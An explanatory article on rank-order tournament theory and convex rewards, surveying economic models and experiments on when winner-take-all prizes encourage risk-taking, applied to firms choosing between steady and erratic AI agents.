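# Tournament incentives and risk-taking: do winner-take-all rewards favour aggressive AI agents?

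## What are rank-order tournaments and convex rewards?

A rank-order tournament is a contest that pays a set prize for each place. The size of a result matters only because it determines a contestant's rank. Economists developed the theory to explain pay inside firms, and others have since applied it to fund managers, golfers and research races. The theory also covers a side effect of paying only for rank, which is that a contestant may gain by making its results more erratic, even if they get worse on average.

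Suppose ten firms compete for one contract. Each uses an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to work on the client's problem, and the client pays only for the best answer. Each firm can choose between an agent that always does solid work and one that is sometimes brilliant, sometimes useless, and somewhat worse on average. If the client paid a fixed price per correct answer, the firm would choose the first agent. The contest makes the choice harder, because solid work that comes third earns as little as useless work. It is an open question whether firms would come to prefer the erratic agent and whether they would be right to, and most of the evidence comes from contests between people.

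### Pay by result and pay by rank

A salesman on commission who sells twice as much earns twice as much, whatever his colleagues sell. Promotion works differently. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, the usual starting point of the field, gave the example of a vice-president whose salary may triple on the day he becomes president of the company. Since his skills don't triple that day, they explained the president's salary as a prize that motivates everyone further down who hopes to win it. In a contest, they wrote, earnings depend on rank order and not on "distance", so a horse that wins by a nose takes the same purse as one that wins by ten lengths.

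Nalebuff and Stiglitz's *Prizes and incentives* (1983), which worked out much of the general theory, found the same pattern throughout economic life: the top student gets the A, the firm with the largest market share becomes the leader, and the salesman who sells the most gets a large bonus. A salesman may therefore earn commission and compete in a tournament at the same time. Patents are a harsh case because the laboratory that finishes second usually gains little from its work. Mutual funds, which pool and invest many people's savings, compete in a tournament that nobody set up. According to *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024), new money tends to flow to the fund with the highest relative performance within a calendar year, and a manager whose fee is a percentage of the assets earns more as they grow.

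The prize spread is the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. Winner-take-all tournaments, which give the whole prize to first place, are the extreme case. Olympic medals are a milder one because they reward the top three. Lazear and Rosen recount that in 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how large the spread should be. He proposed dividing a race's purse between the first and second runners in proportion to how far ahead of the third-best runner each could expect to finish. If speeds follow a bell curve, this makes the first prize about three times the second.

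Paying by rank discards information about how much each person produced, but it can still make sense for at least two reasons. First, it often costs less to see who did better than to measure each person's output. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why salesmen typically work for piece rates while executives compete for promotion. Second, ranking removes the effect of luck that everyone shares. Nalebuff and Stiglitz give the example of a test of unknown difficulty. A fixed scale, with 90 points for an A, is unfair to a class that gets a hard test, but grading by percentile is not, because the difficulty affects all the students being compared. Both reasons may apply to a client choosing among ten answers, since it may know which one it prefers without being able to put a price on any of them.

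### Convex rewards

A reward is convex when it rises faster at the top than at the bottom, so that a gain in performance adds more than an equal loss takes away. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of one dollar for every point above 100, and nothing for a score of 100 or less. An agent that always scores 100 earns no bonus. An agent with an even chance of scoring 80 or 120 has the same average score but earns 10 dollars on average, because it earns 20 dollars when it scores 120 and loses no money when it scores 80. An agent with an even chance of scoring 70 or 120 also earns 10 dollars on average, even though its average score is only 95. A contestant is variance-seeking when it chooses a wider spread of possible results at an equal or lower average, and this bonus rewards that choice.

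In symbols, write *f*(*X*) for the reward that a random score *X* earns, and E for the average over all the possible outcomes. If *f* is convex, then

E[*f*(*X*)] ≥ *f*(E[*X*]),

so the average reward is at least as large as the reward for the average score. Mathematicians know this as Jensen's inequality. For a reward that rises in a straight line the two sides are equal: at a dollar a point, the steady agent and the 80-or-120 agent both bring in 100 dollars.

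The inequality reverses when the reward flattens towards the top, and real contracts often combine both shapes. *Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation* (Bonham, 2019) describes executive bonuses that tend to start only above a minimum threshold, grow with performance within some range, and often stop growing at a cap. A wider spread of outcomes raises the average bonus near the threshold but lowers it near the cap. If the bonus in the example stops growing at a score of 120, an agent that always scores 120 collects 20 dollars, while an agent with an even chance of 100 or 140 collects 10 on average.

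Convexity of this sort can come from an option-like bonus, from a prize for rank, or from losses that fall on someone else.

The bonus above 100 pays off like a call option, the right to buy an asset at a fixed price called the strike price. If the market price ends above the strike price, the holder buys and keeps the difference; otherwise, the holder does nothing. Rasmusen (2007) notes that economists have known since at least Merton's 1973 work that a call option gains value as the underlying asset gets riskier. Someone who works for a threshold bonus holds something similar, with the threshold as the strike price and their own performance as the asset.

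A prize for rank also depends on passing a threshold, but the rivals set it, and nobody knows what it is until the contest is over. Suppose the prize is 100 dollars and the best rival scores 110. The agent that always scores 100 never wins, while the agent that scores 80 or 120 wins half the time and earns 50 dollars on average. If the best rival scores 90 instead, the steady agent wins every time and the erratic one still wins only half the time. A prize for rank therefore rewards a wider spread of scores in the first case but not in the second. As a function of score, the prize is flat, jumps at the threshold and is flat again, so beating 110 by one point earns as much as beating it by fifty. The convexity is in how prizes rise with rank. Under winner-take-all, moving from tenth place to ninth adds nothing, and moving from second to first adds the whole prize. With nine rivals instead of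 one, the score needed to win tends to be higher.

A reward can also be convex because someone else bears the worst losses. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, argued that an entrepreneur whose firm has both debt and outside shareholders will choose activities that leave the firm worth less in total than it would be under a sole owner. Debt gives the owner a reason to take risks. Suppose a firm owes its lenders 90 and its only asset is the proceeds of one project. A safe project brings in 100, so the lenders get 90 and the owner keeps 10. A risky project brings in 80 or 120 with equal chances. If it brings in 120, the owner keeps 30. If it brings in 80, the lenders take all of it and, because the owner's liability is limited, bear the shortfall. Both projects bring in 100 on average, but the risky one gives the owner an average of 15 and the lenders 85, so the owner gains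 5 at the lenders' expense. A firm that runs an AI agent is in much the same position as this owner when customers or strangers bear the losses from the agent's mistakes.

The three can combine. A start-up that runs on borrowed money, pays its staff in share options and competes in a market with room for one winner has all of them, and it may be hard to tell afterwards which one prompted a gamble.

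### Average, spread and lopsidedness

The mean is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how spread out the results are. For the 80-or-120 agent, each result lies 20 points from the mean of 100, so the variance is 400. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 20 points, so it has the same unit as the results.

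Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, which the variance does not capture. Suppose one agent scores 90 nine times out of ten and 190 the tenth time, while another scores 110 nine times out of ten and 10 the tenth time. Both have a mean of 100 and a variance of 900. The first has positive skewness, with many modest results and a few very large ones, as in a lottery or a drug company's portfolio. The second has negative skewness, with mostly good results and an occasional disaster. If the best rival scores 150, the first agent wins one time in ten and the second never wins. If the best rival scores 105, the first still wins one time in ten, but the second wins nine times in ten. Agents with the same mean and variance can therefore have very different chances of winning, and which one does better depends on the score needed to win.

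A contestant can improve its chances by raising the average or by widening the spread. Lazear and Rosen wrote a worker's output as

*q* = μ + ε,

where μ is the level of skill that the worker has invested in, at a cost, and ε is luck, which averages zero. More effort means a higher μ, and it lifts every possible result: 80 or 120 becomes 90 or 130. More risk means a wider ε, and 80 or 120 becomes 60 or 140. A firm can do the former by paying for a better model or for someone to check the work, and the latter by letting its agent stake the whole job on one untried approach, which may cost nothing up front. From outside the two are hard to tell apart. Lazear and Rosen's employer sees the output but has no way to know how much of it came from skill and how much from good fortune, and a client who sees only the winning answer knows less still.

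### Deployers and their agents

The deployer is the person or firm that puts an AI agent to work and receives the gains or losses. The developer is the company that built the underlying model. In the ten-firm case, the contestants are the deployers. In the older theory, by contrast, the contestant is a worker who chooses how hard to work, bears the burden of that effort and collects the prize. An AI agent collects no prize, so any effect of the payoff on behaviour comes first through the firm's decisions about which agent to use, how to instruct it and how closely to watch it.

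An aggressive agent has widely varying results, including large losses, while a cautious agent's results stay in a narrow band. The terms "maximising" and "satisficing" instead describe how an agent picks its actions. A maximising agent always seeks the highest expected score. A satisficing agent accepts any outcome that reaches a set target and does not try to exceed it. How well it does in a contest depends a good deal on how high the target is.

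A maximising agent need not be aggressive, as the sums above show. Offered a sure 100 or an even chance of 70 or 120, an agent that maximises its expected score takes the sure 100, because the gamble averages 95. Against a rival at 110, it then always loses. An agent that maximises its chance of coming first would take the gamble, which wins half the time. An agent built to maximise its score may therefore make the wrong choices for a deployer who wants to win a tournament prize.

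### From pay inside firms to funds and patents

Before Lazear and Rosen, economics had little on the subject beyond a 1953 paper by Milton Friedman. He showed how different social arrangements could produce distributions of income that suit people's taste for risk. Those who like risk end up in occupations where a few win very large prizes, and the rest in occupations where income follows productivity. Lazear and Rosen added the question of incentives. In their basic model, two workers invest in skill early in life, and luck also affects how much each produces. The firm fixes two prizes in advance and gives the larger one to the worker who produces more. A wider gap between the prizes gives both workers more reason to invest.

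Finance researchers took up the idea in the 1990s. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, treated the yearly ranking of mutual funds as a tournament. Using 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991, they tested whether likely losers adjust the risk of their funds differently from likely winners. Melton and Zorn (2000), in *Risk taking in tournaments*, studied professional golf, where the prizes are explicit and the results public. Tournament theory had been applied to innovation almost from the start, with Nalebuff and Stiglitz using the patent race as a running example. They noted that in such a race it makes more sense to assume that only the best result has any value. The same is true for a client who will use one answer out of ten. *Tournament Theory*, a review of thirty years of this work, lists promotion contests, innovation contests and competition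 among franchisees among the theory's uses in management research, and argues that the underlying ideas have become blurred.

Tournament models did not at first let contestants choose how much risk to take. Lazear and Rosen stated in a footnote that their worker has no choice over the variance of his luck, and to the extent that they worried about risk, they worried that risk-averse workers would play too safe. According to *Grind or Gamble?*, an experimental study of contests, most theoretical work dealt with either effort alone or risk-taking alone. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, combined the two by letting contestants in a Lazear-Rosen tournament choose both the mean and the spread of their output. *Distributional Competition* (2026) goes further by modelling contests in which effort and risk-taking are so intertwined that contestants do not choose them separately.

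## When does a prize for coming first reward variance?

Ten firms again compete for one contract, and each now chooses between two agents. The safe agent always produces work worth 10. The risky agent produces work worth 20 with probability *p* and worth nothing otherwise. The client buys only the best work, and firms that tie split the prize. If *p* is 0.15, the risky agent's work is worth 3 on average, compared with 10 for the safe agent's.

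### One gambler among cautious rivals

If all *N* contestants play safe, they tie, and each wins a share of 1/*N*. A contestant that switches to the gamble wins whenever the gamble comes off, because 20 beats everyone else's 10. Its chance of winning is therefore *p*, and it gains by switching if

*p* > 1/*N*.

With ten contestants and *p* = 0.15, the lone gambler wins 15% of the time instead of 10%, even though its average result is 70% lower. It loses little when the gamble fails, because a ten-way tie would have given it only a 10% chance of the prize. A gamble that paid 11 with the same probability would win just as often.

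However, gamblers also compete with one another, so gambling and playing safe each work better when few other firms do the same. If the other nine firms all gamble, a firm that plays safe wins whenever all nine fail, which happens with probability 0.85 to the ninth power, or about 23%. If it gambled too, it would be one of ten identical firms and would win 10% of the time.

The contest settles where neither choice does better than the other. Let *q* be the probability that each contestant gambles. A safe contestant's chance of winning is

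[(1 − *pq*)ᴺ − (*q*(1 − *p*))ᴺ] / [*N*(1 − *q*)].

The first term in the numerator is the chance that nobody scores 20, and the second is the chance that everybody gambled and failed. Their difference is the chance that the prize goes to the safe contestants, who number *N*(1 − *q*) on average. Setting the expression equal to 1/*N* gives a *q* of about 0.63 when *N* is 10 and *p* is 0.15, so roughly six contestants in ten gamble.

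Each firm still wins one time in ten, as it would if all of them had played safe, so the gambling leaves the firms as a group no better off. The average answer falls from 10 to about 5.6, but the best answer, the only one the client uses, rises from 10 to about 16.3 on average. A client who could assign the roles would do a little better with nine gamblers and one safe firm, where the best answer averages 17.7.

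The outcome depends on the number of firms competing. With *p* still at 0.15, up to six firms all play safe, because each then has at least a 1 in 6 chance of winning, and gambling would give it only 15%. With seven to nineteen firms, some gamble and some play safe. With twenty or more, all of them gamble, because a lone safe firm among nineteen gamblers would win 4.6% of the time, just under the 5% it would get by joining them. With fifty firms, a lone safe firm would win about once in 2,900 contests.

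Dekel and Scotchmer asked in 1999 which attitudes to risk spread in a population whose members depend on winner-take-all contests. In this example, the same calculation gives the answer if firms copy whichever kind of agent wins more often. With ten firms, gamblers spread until they make up about 63% of agents, because beyond that point cautious agents win more often. With twenty or more firms, cautious agents disappear.

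All of this assumes that a failed gamble costs nothing except the prize. Suppose the prize is 100 dollars and each failure costs the firm 6 dollars in refunds or repairs. The lone gambler among ten then averages 15 − 0.85 × 6, or 9.90 dollars, slightly less than the 10 dollars it would average by playing safe. A small failure cost is enough to remove the incentive to gamble here, mostly because gambling added only 5 dollars to the expected prize.

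### More rivals, a higher bar

The example covers only one gamble, which combines a lower average with higher variance. March (1991) varied the two separately in *Exploration and exploitation*, a study of how organisations learn. He modelled one organisation competing for first place against a number of identical rivals, with everyone's performance following a bell curve. He then asked which combinations of average and variance would give that organisation more than an equal share of wins.

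Against a single rival, variance alone gives no advantage. If two independent scores have the same average and each is symmetric around it, the gap between them is symmetric around zero, so each contestant wins half the time however much either one's scores vary. A contestant with a higher average wins more than half the time, and a wider spread can shrink that advantage but can't reverse it. March concluded that learning that raises the average is always an advantage in a two-way contest.

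Extra variance starts to help when there are two or more rivals, and a large enough increase can make up for a lower average. March estimated this trade-off by simulation for 10 and for 100 competitors, with 5,000 runs per point. Variance mattered more as the number of competitors grew, and in the limit of infinitely many competitors the average stops mattering.

This is because the score needed to win rises with the number of rivals. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. The table treats these as fixed scores and gives the chance that different kinds of contestant beat each one, where an ordinary rival has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a real contest the score needed to win varies, so the figures are only a rough guide to the chance of winning.

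| Contestant | Bar at 0 | Bar at 1.5 | Bar at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 50% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Better on average (mean 0.5, standard deviation 1) | 69% | 16% | 2.3% |
| More erratic (mean 0, standard deviation 2) | 50% | 23% | 11% |
| More erratic and worse (mean −0.5, standard deviation 2) | 40% | 16% | 6.7% |

At the low bar, the contestant with the better average clearly does better. At the middle bar, the erratic contestant does equally well despite its lower average. At the high bar, it does nearly three times as well, so a contestant in a large field may rationally prefer a lower average if its results also become more erratic.

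Unlike a bell curve, the distribution of results in most real work has unequal tails. March noted that as the number of competitors grows, a contestant's chance of finishing first depends increasingly on the right-hand tail of its results, and its chance of finishing last on the left-hand tail. Standardised methods and better training tend to make work more reliable. If they remove only the very bad results, they reduce the chance of coming last without changing the chance of coming first. If they also remove the very good results, a contestant can become better on average and win less often. March thought that computer-based decision tools would often have this effect, because more data and more careful analysis make decisions more consistent faster than they make them better. He also expected several independent projects to have a better chance of coming first than one coordinated effort,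 although their average result would probably be lower. He deduced these claims from the model and offered no data from firms to support them.

### When most contestants win

A prize for first place is one end of a range. A contest may also reward the top half, or everyone except the bottom tenth. According to Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, the share of contestants who win decides which way to go. If fewer than half win, a contestant improves its chances by raising the variability of its performance. If more than half win, it should lower it. (They use "winner-take-all" for any contest with relatively few winners and relatively large awards, which is looser than a single prize for first place.)

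Suppose the client in the ten-firm example now keeps nine firms and drops only the worst. If all ten play safe, each has a 90% chance of staying. If one firm gambles instead, it stays only when the gamble succeeds, so its chance falls to 15%. Rewarding firms for avoiding last place therefore makes a bad choice of the same gamble that was worthwhile when the prize was for coming first.

Gaba and colleagues found a similar rule for correlation, meaning how far a contestant's results rise and fall with its rivals'. A contestant should lower its correlation with the others when few win and raise it when many do. Suppose nine firms all use the same untried method, which has a 15% chance of success, so they succeed or fail together. A tenth firm that copies them always ties with them and wins 10% of the time. If it picks a different untried method with the same 15% chance of success, it wins about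 20% of the time. Its average and variance are unchanged, so the whole gain comes from the lower correlation. The safe agent does better still against these nine firms, winning 85% of the time, compared with 23% when the nine gambled independently. Firms that run the same underlying model with similar instructions may be in nearly the same position as the nine, if the model tends to fail on the same tasks for all of them.

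The rule still holds when every contestant can adjust its results. Gaba and colleagues found that, in this version, the riskier choice is best whatever the others do if the share of winners is low. Among the ten firms, caution beat gambling once enough firms gambled, because the gamble cut a firm's average from 10 to 3. A contestant that can widen its results without lowering its average has no such reason to hold back. A contestant's standing also matters. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* (Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler, 2004) advises maximum variability from a weak position and minimum variability from a strong one.

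### Choosing the whole distribution

Many earlier models let contestants choose the variance of their results but kept the distribution symmetric. They typically predicted that everyone would choose either the highest or the lowest variance available. A newer group of models lets contestants choose any distribution of results with a fixed average.

Seel and Strack reached this idea in 2013 through a gambling problem. Each player starts with the same stake, plays a game of chance in private and decides when to stop. Anyone who runs out of money is out, and the player who stops with the most wins the whole prize. If the game is fair, the average stake stays the same however long people play. If the odds are slightly against them, players lose more on average the longer they play, but they continue because they care only about finishing first. In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz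 and Zhang (2021) describe Seel and Strack's result that even a small downward drift in the stakes can produce large average losses. The losses are largest when the drift is small, presumably because players soon abandon a plainly bad game.

Nutz and Zhang then asked what prizes an organiser should offer. A risk-averse organiser who cares about the average player in a losing game does better with more equal prizes, because players stop sooner and the largest losses are much smaller. An organiser who wants only the best result, such as a firm running a design competition, should pay the whole prize to first place, whether or not the game favours the players. To get the best result from the fifth-ranked of ten players in a fair game, the organiser should instead pay equal prizes to the first seven.

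A fair game of this kind is mathematically the same as choosing a distribution of scores directly. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) analyses the direct version, in which each contestant picks any distribution of non-negative scores with a fixed mean μ. The contestants then draw their scores independently, and rank decides the prizes.

In this model, firms can't all play safe in equilibrium. Suppose all ten firms score 10 for certain. One of them could instead score 10.1 with 99% probability and 0 otherwise, which would keep its average at almost exactly 10 and let it win 99% of the time. Whenever rivals cluster at a score, a firm can edge past them by accepting a small risk of scoring 0, so firms don't cluster in equilibrium.

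How far do they spread? Under winner-take-all, a contestant that can choose any fair gamble will stop looking for a better one only if its chance of winning rises in a straight line with its score. If a score of 20 won more than twice as often as a score of 10, everyone holding a sure 10 would swap it for an even chance of 20 or nothing. The line starts at zero and must give a contestant with the average score μ a 1/*N* chance, so it reaches certainty at a score of *N*μ. A contestant with score *x* beats all its rivals with probability F(*x*)ᴺ⁻¹, where F(*x*) is the chance that any one rival scores below *x*. The equilibrium is therefore the distribution for which

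F(*x*)ᴺ⁻¹ = *x* / (*N*μ), for *x* between 0 and *N*μ.

With two contestants and an average score of 10, scores spread evenly between 0 and 20. With ten contestants and the same average, they range from 0 to 100 and cluster near the bottom. About 60% of contestants score below 1 and fewer than a quarter score above 10, but the winner scores about 53 on average. This strong positive skewness results from the prize, not from an assumption about the distribution's shape.

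Fang and colleagues proved that, for a given number of contestants, winner-take-all gives the widest spread of results and the most positive skewness. An elimination contest, in which everyone but the last gets the same prize, gives the narrowest spread and the most negative skewness. If prizes rise in equal steps, scores are spread evenly. In contests that give all winners the same prize, the one-half mark that Gaba and colleagues identified still applies, but it separates positive from negative skewness instead of marking a jump from no risk to maximum risk.

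In the model, making prizes more equal can increase risk-taking, contrary to common belief. Risk-taking depends on how much more each place is worth than last place. Suppose four contestants compete for prizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 0.75 is moved from the top prize to the bottom one, making them 1.75, 2, 3 and 3.25. Contestants then take more risk, because third place is worth only 0.25 more than last, down from 1, so they lose less by falling from third to last. For the same reason, punishing only the worst performer reduces risk-taking, while extending the punishment to the next few from the bottom raises it again. A firm that penalises its weakest staff to discourage gambling could therefore encourage it by penalising too many of them.

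Adding contestants who compete for the same prizes also widens the spread, in line with March. Fang and colleagues predicted that increasing contestants and prizes in proportion, for example from two contestants and one winner to 200 contestants and 100 winners, leaves the range of scores unchanged but clusters the scores at the two ends. A contestant in the larger contest knows fairly precisely what score will put it in the top half, so scores just short of that are wasted.

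These results assume that each contestant's average performance is fixed. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) instead lets contestants choose how much effort to make as well as how much risk to take.

### A test with 336 students

Most experiments on risk in contests have let subjects choose either the variance of their results or how much to put into a risky asset. They found that risk-taking depended on factors including the number of contestants, the proportion of winners and, in a 2014 experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy, how often contestants received feedback on their peers' performance. These designs can't show whether people choose skewed results when a contest rewards skew.

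Fang and colleagues had each subject construct a distribution of scores with an on-screen tool called a distribution builder. Each subject placed 100 markers, each worth a 1% chance, on scores from 0 to 50. A marker on score *k* used *k* units of a 900-unit budget. A subject who wanted no risk could put all 100 markers on 9, which used exactly the whole budget. To have a chance of scoring 36, a subject had to put other markers below 9. The computer then drew a score from each subject's distribution, ranked the group and awarded the prizes.

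The 336 students, recruited at Wuhan University in early 2023, each took part in one of seven treatments. Groups of two, four or six played 20 rounds together and saw one another's scores after each round, but not the distributions behind them. One randomly chosen round counted for payment, and students earned 82 yuan on average for a session of about 90 minutes. The five four-player treatments had the same total prize money and the same lowest prize, and differed only in how the rest was divided. The table compares the model's predictions with the average of what subjects built.

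| Contest | Prizes, lowest to highest | Standard deviation: predicted | Observed | Skewness: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all, four players | 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| Convex | 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| Linear | 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Concave | 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| Elimination | 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −1.06 | −0.97 |
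| Winner-take-all, two players | 10, 370 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Six players, three winners | 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0 | −0.42 |

In the four-player contests, more convex prizes produced wider and more positively skewed results. The order matches the prediction exactly, and all the pairwise differences are clearly significant except those between two neighbouring pairs, convex against linear and concave against elimination. Going from linear to convex prizes raised the standard deviation by only 0.5, while going from convex to winner-take-all raised it by a further 3.3.

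Adding rivals also increased the spread of results. When two more players joined a two-player winner-take-all contest, the standard deviation rose from 6.2 to 9.2 and skewness from −0.16 to 0.40. Going from two players and one winner to six players and three winners did not increase the spread, although slightly more of the markers sat away from the middle, as the theory had predicted.

The subjects took less risk than the model predicts in the contests that reward it most, and they favoured lottery-like results less than it predicts. Only the four-player winner-take-all contest produced positive skewness. The model predicts positive skewness in the convex treatment too, but the observed skewness was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Behaviour in the linear, concave and elimination contests was close to the theory. People may need a really extreme prize before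 they will accept failing most of the time, or they may have found it awkward to build a long thin tail out of 100 markers. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Its evidence on the direction of the effect is fairly strong, because the students always had a perfectly safe option, taking risk did not lower their average result, and the amount of risk they took depended on the prizes and the number of rivals. It provides little evidence about gambles that lower the average, since the budget never required a sensible subject to accept a lower average in order to take more risk.

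### Rivals close behind

Outside the laboratory, contestants usually choose how fast to work rather than picking a distribution of outcomes from a menu, and working faster leads to more mistakes. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) models this kind of risk and tests the model on professional biathletes.

In the model, a contestant's score is its starting position plus its speed, minus its mistakes. Working faster raises the best score it could reach and the average size of its mistakes by the same amount, so speed widens the spread of scores without changing the average. Mistakes follow an exponential distribution, so small ones are common and very large ones are rare. Scores are therefore negatively skewed, so the contestant usually scores somewhat above its average and occasionally scores far below it.

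The rule that variance is useless against a single rival relied on symmetry, so it fails here, where outcomes are asymmetric. Suppose two contestants have the same average, but one works fast enough for its mistakes to be twice as large. The faster one wins about 60% of the time. Against nine steady rivals it wins about 43% of the time, compared with an equal share of 10%. So a contestant can gain from risk without relying on rare big wins, and one that looks reliable on most days may be taking a great deal of risk. The advantage disappears once everyone speeds up, and in the model everyone then ends up working faster than they would like.

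Gürtler and colleagues found that contestants in this model take more risk when there are more of them and when they start closer together. Biathlon fits the model well. Competitors ski a lap, stop to shoot at five targets, and have distance or time added for each miss. In the two formats studied, the mass start and the pursuit, everyone is on the course at once over five laps with four rounds of shooting, and the first across the line wins. Skiing hard just before the range tires athletes and worsens their aim, and in the data, faster skiing on that stretch did lead to more misses. The researchers measured risk by the time each athlete took to ski the last stretch before the fourth and final shoot.

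Athletes skied that stretch faster when more rivals were within a short time of them, ahead or behind, and when the nearest rival was closer. The researchers controlled for current rank, so the pattern isn't simply that trailing athletes take more risks. Athletes who described themselves in a survey as more risk-loving also skied the stretch faster, which supports using speed as a measure of risk-taking. Controlling for these risk preferences did not change the effect of competition. Unlike several earlier studies of sport, the study found no significant difference between men and women.

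The weak point in this evidence is that faster skiing may not be deliberate risk-taking. An athlete with rivals a few seconds away may speed up because company helps with pacing, or out of excitement, without weighing the extra misses. The athlete misses more shots either way, and the reason may not matter much to an employer. Gürtler and colleagues draw on Baron and Kreps's distinction between "star" jobs, where a brilliant result helps far more than a poor one hurts, and "guardian" jobs, where a bad result is a disaster and a good one is barely better than average. For guardian jobs, they advise employers to avoid bonuses and promotions based on relative performance, and even to keep employees from learning how they compare with their colleagues.

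## Do steep prizes raise effort as well as risk?

Employers offer large prizes for coming first because they expect people to work harder to win them. Most of the models so far leave out effort, since they fix a contestant's average result and let it choose only the spread. When contestants choose both effort and risk, the choices affect each other, because effort does less to improve the chance of winning when the result depends more on luck.

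### Effort when the noise is fixed

Lazear and Rosen solved the case of two identical contestants, whose output is effort *e* plus luck, or noise, ε. The first contestant wins if its lead in effort is larger than the second's lead in luck, ε₂ − ε₁. Let *g* be the probability density of that difference in luck. If both work equally hard, *g*(0) measures how likely a near tie is. A little extra effort changes the result only in near ties, so each extra unit adds about *g*(0) to the chance of winning. If *W* is the prize spread, that is worth *W* × *g*(0). Each contestant works until one more unit of effort costs as much as it brings in:

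*c*′(*e*) = *W* × *g*(0),

where *c*′(*e*) is the marginal cost of effort.

Suppose effort *e* costs *e*²/2, which makes the marginal cost *e*, and each contestant's noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The difference between two such noises has standard deviation σ√2, so *g*(0) is 1/(2σ√π), and

*e* = *W* / (2σ√π).

With a spread of 100 dollars and σ = 10, each contestant's effort is about 2.8. Doubling the noise to σ = 20 halves effort to about 1.4. Effort is also proportional to the spread, so doubling the spread doubles it. Effort does not depend on the level of the prizes, so prizes of 1,100 and 1,000 dollars produce the same effort as prizes of 100 and 0, although the higher prizes may persuade more people to enter.

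An employer can therefore make up for noise by widening the prize spread. If σ rises to 20, a spread of 200 brings effort back to 2.8. Lazear and Rosen showed that with the right spread, risk-neutral workers (who care only about their average earnings) work exactly as hard as they would if the firm paid them the value of what they produced.

The formula fails when there is too little noise. At σ = 1, the formula gives an effort of 28, which would cost each contestant about 400 dollars for an even chance at 100. Each would rather give up, and then the other could win with hardly any effort. In this example, the equilibrium disappears once σ falls below about 2.8. Lazear and Rosen concluded that contests are feasible only when chance plays a significant part.

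### Effort when contestants choose the noise

Hvide found that letting risk-neutral workers choose σ changes Lazear and Rosen's result, contrary to a footnote in their paper. Equal rivals each win half the time however noisy the contest is, but the noise affects how hard both of them work. Suppose each contestant first chooses a σ of 10 or 20, sees the other's choice, and then decides how hard to work. The winner gets 100 dollars and the loser nothing.

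| Noise chosen | Effort of each contestant | Average earnings of each, after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose 10 | 2.8 | $46.00 |
| One chooses 10, the other 20 | 1.8 | $48.40 |
| Both choose 20 | 1.4 | $49.00 |

A contestant earns more by choosing a spread of 20, whatever its rival does. It wins no more often, but both contestants can put in less effort. Kräkel (2007), in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, compared this to implicit collusion. The employer pays the same 100 dollars for half the effort. In a contest with many rivals, by contrast, contestants may take risks because a wider spread can raise their chance of winning.

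Hvide concluded that standard tournament prizes lead to excessive risk-taking and little effort, and that a prize for the most moderate output could reverse this. He suggested that the problem with standard prizes might help explain why firms tie executives' pay to their rivals' performance less often than theory implies they should. According to Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), pervasive risk-taking is a robust prediction of later theoretical work on contests in which contestants can influence their risk.

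In Hvide's equilibrium, a steeper prize raises effort from a low level but does not raise risk, because contestants already take as much risk as they can at any prize. If nothing limits the risk they can take, effort falls to nearly zero and a larger prize barely raises it.

The common assumption fits better when noise is costly. Suppose a contestant must pay 5 dollars, perhaps for repairs, to raise σ from 10 to 20. With a prize of 100 dollars, neither does so, because the first to switch would save only 2.40 dollars of effort. With a prize of 300 dollars, the first to switch saves 21.50 dollars and the second saves 5.40, both more than the 5 dollar cost, so both switch. Trebling the prize therefore doubles the noise and raises effort by only half, from 2.8 to 4.2. Effort would have risen to 8.5 if σ had stayed at 10.

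All of this requires contestants to see each other's risk before they choose their effort. Suppose both plan on a σ of 20 and an effort of 1.4, and one secretly switches to a σ of 10. Its effort now counts for more and its rival doesn't respond, so it gains about 7 cents by raising its effort to 1.8. If both instead plan on a σ of 10, one that secretly switches to 20 and reduces its effort gains about 54 cents. Neither plan is stable, although the incentive to switch to the higher risk is stronger. Firms that can't see how their rivals have set up their AI agents may be choosing effort without knowing their rivals' risk, which makes Hvide's result less certain for them.

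### Unequal and overconfident contestants

Noise reduces effort among equals because it makes near ties rarer. When one contestant is much better, near ties are already rare, and noise can make them more common. Suppose the stronger contestant starts with a lead of *d*. Extra effort now matters only when luck almost exactly cancels the lead, so the density at *d* replaces the density at zero, and both contestants choose

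*e* = [*W* / (2σ√π)] × exp(−*d*² / 4σ²).

With a spread of 100 and a lead of 30, effort is 0.3 when the noise, σ, is 10, because the stronger contestant wins 98% of the time and neither has much reason to try. When σ is 20, the weaker contestant wins 14% of the time and effort rises to 0.8. With a lead of 1, the same increase in noise halves effort, almost exactly as it does between equal contestants.

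Kräkel and Sliwka (2004), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, studied contests between people of different ability. Earlier researchers expected the stronger contestant to play safe and the weaker one to gamble, but Kräkel and Sliwka showed that both may choose high risk, or both low. In the example, a favourite with a lead of 1 over an erratic rival does better by becoming erratic too, because its expected prize falls by 37 cents but it saves 59 cents of effort. With a lead of 5, its expected prize would fall by 1.83 dollars and it would save only 55 cents, so it stays steady. When the lead is very large, extra risk would make both contestants work harder, so both have a reason to keep risk low.

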